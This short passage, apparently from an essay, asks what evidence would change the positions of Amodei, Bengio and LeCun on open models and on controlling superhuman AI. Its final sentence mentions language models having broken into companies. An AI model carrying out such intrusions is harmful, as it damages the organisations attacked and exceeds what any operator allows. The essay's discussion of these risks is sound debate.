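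**What would change their minds?** Amodei has said fairly clearly that tests should decide whether open models are more dangerous. If independent evaluators repeatedly found no extra danger, he would have to accept that result or show that his answer was insincere. Bengio argues that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI reliably behave as its developers intend, so a method that survived serious attempts to break it should reassure him. LeCun wrote in 2024 that before anyone worried about controlling superhuman AI, they should have at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat. He has not proposed a test for that. Language models have since proved famous theorems and broken into companies, but this has not persuaded him that they qualify.
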